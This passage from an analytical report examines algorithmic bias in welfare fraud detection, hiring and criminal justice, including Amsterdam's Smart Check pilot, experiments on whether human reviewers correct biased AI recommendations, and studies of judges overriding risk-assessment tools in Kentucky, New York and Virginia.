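The objection is weaker when the organisation shares out a fixed number of places. In the Kansas mental health programme, every place one person lost went to someone else who needed it. Medical diagnosis is different, because missing more tumours in men doesn't help women.

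A developer can guard against levelling down by setting a minimum standard for each group, such as missing no more than 10% of tumours in either sex, and by publishing each group's error rates as well as the gap between them. Meeting such a standard may take better data or a better model, which is harder than adjusting a threshold. Hardt and colleagues argue that a bank that loses money on its mistakes has a reason to make that effort. A hospital has less reason, because its patients suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

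### Corrections that fail on new people

Developers correct for bias using the records they have, but the model is then used on people who are not in those records. Weerts gives the example of a model trained on hiring decisions in shops, which may be unsuitable for hiring in health care. A change in the law can have the same effect. If a government changes who qualifies for a benefit, its past decisions are no longer a reliable guide to who should receive it.

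Fraud detection is especially difficult because agencies know the truth only about the people they investigated. Suppose an agency investigates the 1,000 most suspicious of its 10,000 applicants and finds problems in 500 cases. If 3% of the other 9,000 also have problems, the true base rate is under 8%, but a model trained on the investigations will learn from data where the rate is 50%. The agency also can't calculate the false positive or false negative rate for all applicants, so it can't be sure that a correction has equalised either rate between groups.

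Investigating a random sample would solve much of this, and Weerts reports that Dutch organisations increasingly collect such data. The data professionals described several obstacles. Inspectors see little point in visits where they expect to find nothing. When violations are rare, the sample has to be large. If 3% of applications involve a violation, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30 violations. And it would be wrong to lend money to people who almost certainly can't repay it just to find out what happens.

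Corrections do sometimes carry over. The Kansas thresholds still worked in a later period, though in the same county and for the same programme.

### When the sensitive data is missing

Organisations often lack the data they need to compare groups. Dutch organisations usually know people's age and sex, so they tend to test for bias on those. They seldom have data on migration background or sexual orientation, partly because privacy law restricts its use. Even when they hold sensitive data for another purpose, it can take years to work out whether they may use it to test for discrimination.

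Some organisations that Weerts studied tried using postcodes instead. Postcodes can reveal a possible problem but not much more. If 30% of a district's residents have a migration background and the district has a high rate of fraud checks, the agency doesn't know whether it is checking those residents or their neighbours.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has records of individuals' migration background, but not of their religion or sexual orientation. It can help public bodies with research under strict conditions. Researchers at the government's economic policy bureau have built a tool that lets an agency test its algorithm through a third party without seeing the sensitive data. Several of the data professionals were uneasy about collecting such data at all, because it can leak or be misused.

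More data does not always solve the problem. If a dataset has only ten women's CVs, selecting one more woman changes their selection rate by ten percentage points. An organisation that doesn't know who belongs to which group can't check its AI system for bias, but this is not a reason to prefer human decisions, because it can't check its staff for bias either.

### Treating a gap without finding its cause

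Weerts's main objection is that most "debiasing" methods treat fairness as an optimisation problem, with a limit on some gap between groups. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology, where Weerts works, quotes her as saying "there are a billion ways to achieve that". Many of them have little to do with why anybody wanted the groups to be equal.

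Suppose a fraud model has a higher false positive rate for migrants. The data about migrants may be too thin for the model to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, in which case the agency needs more or better data. Or past investigators may have recorded innocent mistakes by people with poor Dutch as fraud, in which case it needs new labels. Or migrants may really break a rule more often, perhaps because they are poorer and the rule is hard for poor people to follow, in which case someone has to decide whether the agency should act on that difference. A constraint on the gap would push the model towards equal false positive rates in all three cases.

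When the labels are bad, a constraint that equalises error rates may not help the right people. An employer may suspect that its managers once rejected good female applicants, but not know which applicants those were. Equalising error rates against those old decisions could pick them out only by luck.

Some questions cannot be answered with a number. Weerts describes a disagreement about whether to treat cash payments as a sign of fraud. Some people think this is reasonable, while others think the link is too weak to justify the risk of discrimination, since there are many honest reasons to pay in cash.

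None of the 14 data professionals reported using debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to use them. This suggests the methods are rare in the Dutch public sector, but it doesn't show whether they work. The Kansas results are evidence that at least one method can work, though Weerts could reply that equal results on recorded returns to jail mean less if the police watch some people more closely. She objects to only one way of using the pipeline, since her own remedies include other pipeline interventions, such as collecting better data, choosing a better label and picking the fairest of several equally accurate models.

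Weerts wrote the report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The institute's summary, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), warns that optimisation methods are often ineffective in practice and can make discrimination worse. It also says that organisations are not allowed to use an algorithm if they can't stop it from selecting a protected group too often without justification. Weerts told Cursor that it should be possible to use such algorithms properly in some cases, but questioned whether it was worth the expense.

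### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most to build a fair AI system for welfare. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

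They had reason to be careful because, by 2019, the national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

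Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the algorithm. Privacy law prevented the investigative newsroom from seeing individual records, so it wrote tests that the city ran on the real data.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
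| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it made the problem look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 1.7 times by the false positive rate.

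The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

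The data scientists reweighted the training records so that ratings no longer favoured people with a Western nationality. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants.

The fix did not remove the bias against men, which the city made no attempt to correct. The difference in how often flags were wrong grew, as expected when two groups have different base rates. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that disparity also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that fixing one gap could leave others that would be hard to detect, such as one affecting migrant women.

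The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the whole idea. After its members raised concerns, the city cut the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model.

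### What happened in the live pilot

The city went ahead and began scoring real applications with the corrected model in 2023. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city also planned human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions to discourage automation bias.

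Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. It was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children.

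Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model's threshold, a risk score of 0.56, was therefore too low, and that raising it would have fixed this part of the problem.

Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction may have worked for people the city had already investigated but gone too far with ordinary applicants. The labels were also partly subjective, so the results could shift if different staff judged the cases. Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.2%), the difference could easily be due to luck.

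The pilot is strong evidence that a correction can look successful in tests and fail in use. It also shows how fairness measures conflict in practice. It is weaker evidence that missing data caused the failure, since the city knew people's nationality and sex and still failed to equalise results between groups. It reveals little about levelling down, because the published gaps do not show whether reweighting closed them by helping one group or harming the other.

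The city found the problem by comparing groups, a form of institutional oversight. The planned reviews of individual cases would not have revealed it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but they could not promise that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

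### The caseworkers as a baseline

Amsterdam then went back to the caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this. By stopping the pilot, the city avoided one biased system but chose to keep using another. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

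The question is fair, and the city could ask it only because it had measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Without those figures, officials would have compared Smart Check with an imaginary unbiased process.

But the comparison does not show that the city should have kept the model. Smart Check sent more people to investigators without being clearly better at choosing them, so it would have caused more needless investigations even if its bias had been no worse. It is also unclear how good the comparison was, because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

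Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, thought neither system was fair. She said the council had always called the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the distrust welfare recipients faced. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

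## Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations in experiments?

Amsterdam trained its staff to resist automation bias, but the Smart Check pilot could not show how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer would have caught. An experiment suits this question better because researchers can control how biased the advice is, give many people the same cases with different advice or none, and compare their choices.

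### How case review can fail

Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant with a Turkish name 60 out of 100 and an equally qualified applicant with a German name 70. A recruiter can change the scores but might leave them alone because they came from a computer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It also includes missing a problem that the machine did not flag.

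The recruiter might also follow the model only when its recommendation fits their stereotypes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who called this selective adherence. Their participants judged teachers with the help of predictions about the teachers' performance. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias.

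A recruiter who is prejudiced against Turkish applicants may reject them whatever the model's score, so even a perfectly fair model may offer them little protection. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's recommendation even when following it would give better results, makes this more likely because the recruiter then relies more on their own judgement.

In experiments, people have relied on algorithms both too much and too little. Participants in *Putting a human in the loop* followed recommendations from algorithms more closely than almost identical ones from people. But when Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, the radiologists paid them too little attention and did not perform better on average. In a fact-checking task, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions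 too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on the situation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while being accountable to others for a decision reduced it.

### What one reviewer can see

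A careful, unprejudiced reviewer can still miss bias because, as with the doctors in the health-care case, a gap between groups is not visible in any single file. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in Group A and 30% in Group B. A reviewer who investigated 30 honest applicants from each group would find, on average, 6 wrongful flags in Group A and 9 in Group B. But by chance, about one reviewer in five would find at least as many in Group A as in Group B.

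A standard formula gives the number of honest applicants, *n*, that the reviewer needs from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of wrongful flags. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups' rates are really equal. Setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. So:

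n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1²

n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The reviewer needs about 290 honest applicants from each group, or 580 in total, and has to know that they were honest. If the rates were 20% and 25%, the reviewer would need about 1,090 from each group. If the rates were 20% and 30% but only one honest applicant in ten belonged to Group B, the reviewer would need about 1,800 in total.

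Reviewers who see only the people the model flagged can't calculate these rates, however long they work. Other reviewers may see enough cases in a year or two, but they would have to record each person's group and keep count.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach made the pattern much easier to see. They asked 260 German speakers, most of whom had never worked in human resources, to help fill two jobs. For each job, participants saw eight applicants on one page, with photos, names, qualifications and scores from a simulated algorithm. In the biased version, the two Turkish applicants scored about 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans and never made the final selection.

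When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of the people who had used the biased version had not noticed the bias. Those with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were less likely to notice it.

But participants could also change the scores. Compared with people who saw the fair version, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered those of the matching Germans. Based on the paper's averages, this closed about 4 points of the 10-point gap. People can apparently correct part of a bias without recognising it. This may be because participants saw two very similar careers with different scores on the same page, a comparison that a recruiter who opens the files a week apart can't make.

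The experiment provides only weak evidence of selective adherence. The researchers compared three measures of people's attitudes with how much those people changed the scores for each job. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was small.

### The European Commission's experiment

The largest of these experiments with professionals comes from the European Commission's research centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers in hiring and lending would correct a discriminatory AI system and whether they would accept a fairer one.

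The researchers first needed applicants whose later performance they could measure, so they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In one, which stood in for doing a job, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each person received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30% at each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried a toolkit of bias-reduction methods but could not get satisfactory results for both variables at the same time. Removing the two variables lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. All the figures may be too high because the researchers did not use a separate set of test data. Removing variables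 can also leave proxies for them in the data, as the census examples showed, and income may be one here.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. All of them saw each applicant's characteristics, and the professionals with a model also saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually done. The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would not.

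The professionals hardly followed either model. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, so the researchers describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion.

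Even so, the models changed who got chosen:

| Professionals with | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| The fair model | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| The generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse a bias if it always pushes in the same direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose professionals without AI choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs made up of a man and a woman. A model that always prefers the man changes their minds in five of those 52 pairs, so they now choose the woman 47 times. They still disagree with the model in almost half the pairs, but they have gone from favouring women to favouring men.

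Before seeing any applicants, the professionals had also said what kinds of people they preferred. German and Italian professionals each tended to prefer people of their own nationality. These preferences predicted their choices about as well with a model as without one, so they seem to have combined the model's bias with their own. If they had used the AI mainly as an excuse to do what they already wanted, their preferences should have mattered more when they had a model.

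The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. This matters if the employer tells them to trust the software. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment provided neither, and many real jobs don't either. Unlike the participants, though, real recruiters have a full CV and don't choose candidates by how fast they can add.

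### When the candidates are equally good

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found people much more willing to follow a biased recommendation. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through a website for paid research participants. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant. The researchers gave these four work histories that other people had rated as similarly good, and signalled race through names and membership of student and community groups. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

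Participants did the first round without AI. In each of the other three, a simulated AI system recommended two candidates, with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias, in random order. The moderate bias copied what the researchers had measured in real language models. With severe bias, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Anyone who ruled out the unqualified candidate had to leave out one of the four good ones. The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than non-white ones:

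| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No bias | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The participants showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI or with unbiased AI. When the AI was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues could not detect a difference between the participants' choices and the AI's.

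The paper's headline figure, that people followed the bias up to 90% of the time, applies only to high-status jobs and the severe bias. It counts rounds rather than candidates, and means that in 90% of these rounds the good candidate who missed out was not white. Someone who accepted both of the AI's white candidates still had to choose a third person, who would usually be one of the two non-white candidates.

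People with a low opinion of the AI were still influenced by it. Participants who thought its recommendations were poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against those candidates. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when the severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to notice when it matches familiar stereotypes. A reviewer who is alert to prejudice against Black applicants might therefore miss a different bias in the model.

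The researchers discarded about a third of the rounds, either because participants had picked the unqualified candidate or because an error had made the AI recommend groups at the wrong rates. Discarding them probably matters little because the main effect is so large.

### Why the two studies differ

Choosing at random would give about 50% in both experiments, so chance doesn't explain the difference between 55% and 90%. The professionals in Europe were paid according to their choices, while the Americans each got $8.65 whatever they chose. A flat payment gives people little reason to question a recommendation. But the professionals would have earned more by following the models, so their incentive should have led them to follow the models more. They got no feedback that would have shown them this.

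The studies also differed in what they told participants. Gaudeul and colleagues told people that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, while Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study until the end. A warning could well make people distrust an AI system, but it can't explain the whole difference in results, because the professionals with the fair model were told that it would *not* make them discriminate and still did not follow it any more often.

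The task itself probably matters more. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one over the other. The American participants had four good candidates, four minutes and no strong reason to leave out any one of them, so they used the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The candidates it favoured were just as good as the others, so following it was not a mistake in any single round and was unfair only as a pattern across rounds.

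The participants' experience may have mattered too. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who make forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

These explanations are hard to separate because the two experiments differed in all these ways. If the task is the main reason, a real recruiter might override a biased model when one applicant is clearly better but follow it when choosing among the many who are about equally good. Small differences in scores also decide which of those similar applicants make the shortlist.

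### Teachers and unfair marks

Professionals don't always resist a machine's recommendations. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on a marking task with an easily calculated answer. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the mark should have been 8. For others, only one was correct, so it should have been 2. The researchers said that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, and asked the teachers for their own mark.

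They then calculated what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|

When the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from AI. That is a gap of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average error. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

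This measure, whose name is easy to misunderstand, is how far a mark is from the correct one. It does not compare boys with girls or one ethnic group with another. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says the team may later study whether AI reduces or amplifies the biases teachers bring to grading.

The result still matters for bias, because an AI system could mark one group's work too harshly. If teachers treated those marks as they did in the experiment, they would remove only about half of a three-point error. They left almost as much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had given the mark, so automation bias accounts for only the extra 0.2 or 0.3 points they left when they thought the mark came from AI.

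It is less clear why the teachers deferred to the AI when it was strict. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it graded strictly. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about competence only after the teachers had given a mark, and they present the explanation as suggestive.

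The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. An employer might naturally choose such people to check an AI system. However, the differences between these teachers and the rest are uncertain because some of the estimates overlap.

### Do explanations help?

In the Commission's experiment, showing reviewers the reasons for a model's scores did not stop its bias from affecting their choices. People with the generic model could see that it had given a man a good grade for being male and a woman a bad one for being female. They could have ignored those grades and used the rest, but their choices still shifted towards men.

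Explanations of individual scores may not be enough, so Daish, Dix and colleagues (*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 2026) told people how the model performed for different groups. A chart showed how much less reliable the AI's recommendations to deny parole were for one race than for another, and how much each piece of information contributed to the difference.

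The researchers asked 48 Americans with no special expertise, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant people parole. The cases came from the COMPAS data, but they copied each criminal record so that it appeared equally often for Black and white men and women. Differences in the records therefore could not explain any difference in how participants treated the groups. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart.

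For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points without AI to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with the chart. The gap between men and women also fell. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations led to significantly fairer decisions.

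However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. This matters because even someone with no bias will treat two small groups differently by chance. Imagine a participant who tosses a coin for each of four Black and four white candidates. Denying parole to three of one group and two of the other would already produce a gap of 25 points. For *m* candidates of each race, the average gap from coin tosses is:

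expected gap = C(2m, m) / 4ᵐ

C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. With four candidates of each race, it is 70, and 70/256 is 27.3%. The same calculation for the other two parts of the experiment gives results very close to what the researchers found:

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap found | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
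| Average gap from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

So the gaps might have shrunk in the same way even if the chart had done nothing. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem from the different numbers of decisions. The close match with coin tosses is a strong reason to doubt this. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each part would show whether the chart itself reduced the gaps.

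They also found that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, even though overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Small numbers may have distorted this result as well. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if people were right 60% of the time, more than half of all their denials combined must have been correct. The average could be as low as 45% only because the researchers calculated the share separately for each person, and some people denied parole to very few candidates.

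The chart did not clearly reduce automation bias. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the software harder to use with the chart. When the researchers asked which group the AI was biased against, only 60% of the answers were right.

The experiment's results are also hard to apply to a real parole board because the AI's recommendations were right only half the time by design and the charts showed random numbers, so neither gave participants useful information. A chart based on a real model's errors could work better, or it could make people distrust good advice.

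### Training, checking and feedback

Employers already use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. These timed sorting tasks measure, for example, how quickly someone connects white people with high status. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants such a test before they chose candidates and others afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13 percentage points more likely to go against the stereotype for a job, for instance by choosing more Black candidates for high-status jobs.

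This is a modest but interesting result for a test that takes about five minutes. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so taking it may just have reminded them about stereotypes, an effect that could wear off within a day. Taking the test also did not clearly make people less likely to follow the AI.

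Employers could also get people to check the AI's work more thoroughly. *Check the box!* found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected how well they chose which applicants to consider further. It also found early evidence that how an organisation runs the process and how the software is designed both matter. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people who changed more scores were more likely to notice the bias, although this doesn't show which caused which. Thorough checking also uses up the time that the employer hoped to save.

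The European Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. One reviewer may see too few cases to reveal a bias, but the organisation could overcome this by combining its reviewers' cases. If ten reviewers each see 30 honest applicants from Group A and 30 from Group B, they will together see 300 from each group. That is enough to detect the gap between 20% and 30%, which no reviewer could reliably find alone. None of these experiments tested whether giving reviewers such figures makes their decisions fairer.

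## What happened where officials and recruiters could override an algorithm?

Judges, social workers and recruiters override algorithms as part of their jobs. Unlike most people in the experiments, they often have information about a case that the algorithm lacks, and their decisions have real consequences. Field studies of their work are harder to interpret because researchers can rarely decide who gets a recommendation and often can't find out what would have happened if an official had decided differently.

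### Bail in Kentucky and New York

When US police arrest someone, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home before trial, and on what terms. Many judges set money bail, a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants whom a scoring tool rated at low or moderate risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges could override the recommendation.

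According to The Intercept (2020), law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after the change. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges had gone back to their old habits. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

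To see whether Black and white defendants benefited equally, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined 142,089 of the state's bail decisions. Judges could already see the risk ratings before June 2011, so the recommendation was the main thing that changed. High-risk defendants never got one, which makes them a useful comparison group:

effect = change for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

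The recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after Albright accounted for their exact risk scores. Before the change, judges had treated the two groups about equally. Afterward the gap was 9.3 points. It would still have been 3.3 points if every judge had always followed the recommendation, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

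This does not mean that individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright allowed for each judge responding differently to the new policy, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had found much the same when she allowed for differences between courts. An invented example shows how a gap can appear even though each judge treats both groups identically:

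| Released without money bail | Judge X | Judge Y | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 54 of 90 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 74 of 140 (53%) |
| Black defendants | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

Judge Y follows the recommendation less often and sees most of the Black defendants. In Kentucky, when the Black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was typically 4.1 points smaller, compared with an average response of about 15 points. Reviewing one judge's cases for unequal treatment could not reveal this difference between judges.

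It is less clear why these judges responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges may feel less protected in places with more Black defendants. But the link with race was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a revised version of the paper, focuses on the recommendation's overall effect and drops the section on race. It estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, after accounting for judges who ignored the risk ratings before 2011.

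The racial gap in New York City is harder to explain by where judges work. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) gives figures for a tool that estimates whether defendants will return to court:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Judge released on a promise to return (violent felony cases) | 26% | 32% | 43% |
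| Judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Judges followed the tool most often in the Bronx and Brooklyn and least often in Staten Island, where a smaller share of residents are Black. These differences would therefore tend to narrow the citywide gap, the opposite of what happened in Kentucky.

Some of the gap may still have causes other than prejudice. "Violent felony" covers crimes that vary widely in seriousness, and a judge may consider the charge or the defendant's record as well as the chance of a missed court date. The figures don't compare defendants with the same charges and records, so they can't show how much of the gap these differences explain.

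### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia have used risk scores when deciding whether to send someone to jail or prison after a conviction. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. The state wanted to spare the quarter with the lowest risk, so it recommended probation or another lighter punishment for them.

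Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared these offenders with others who were not eligible for a score, before and after the change. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for lighter punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave the lighter punishment to fewer than half of those recommended for it. Longer sentences for people with high scores offset the leniency towards people with low ones, so overall incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either.

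Stevenson and Doleac built their own model of reoffending to test whether judges overrode the tool because they knew more about the risk. If judges had been spotting dangerous people whom the tool had missed, they should have been stricter with people whom the second model rated as riskier, but they weren't. The test isn't conclusive because the second model also relied on written records, so it could not account for, for instance, a defendant having just started treatment for addiction.

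The judges seem to have had other aims. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 points more likely to get a lighter punishment than older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool:

| Change in the chance of jail or prison, compared with other defendants | Actual | If judges had always followed the tool |
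|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23 | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black defendants | No clear change | +3.7 points |

By overriding the tool, judges prevented most of the harm it would have done to young defendants. Whether this was good depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more, so someone who mainly wants to prevent crime will see these overrides as mistakes, while someone who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will see them as just. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say in the abstract of the published version that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

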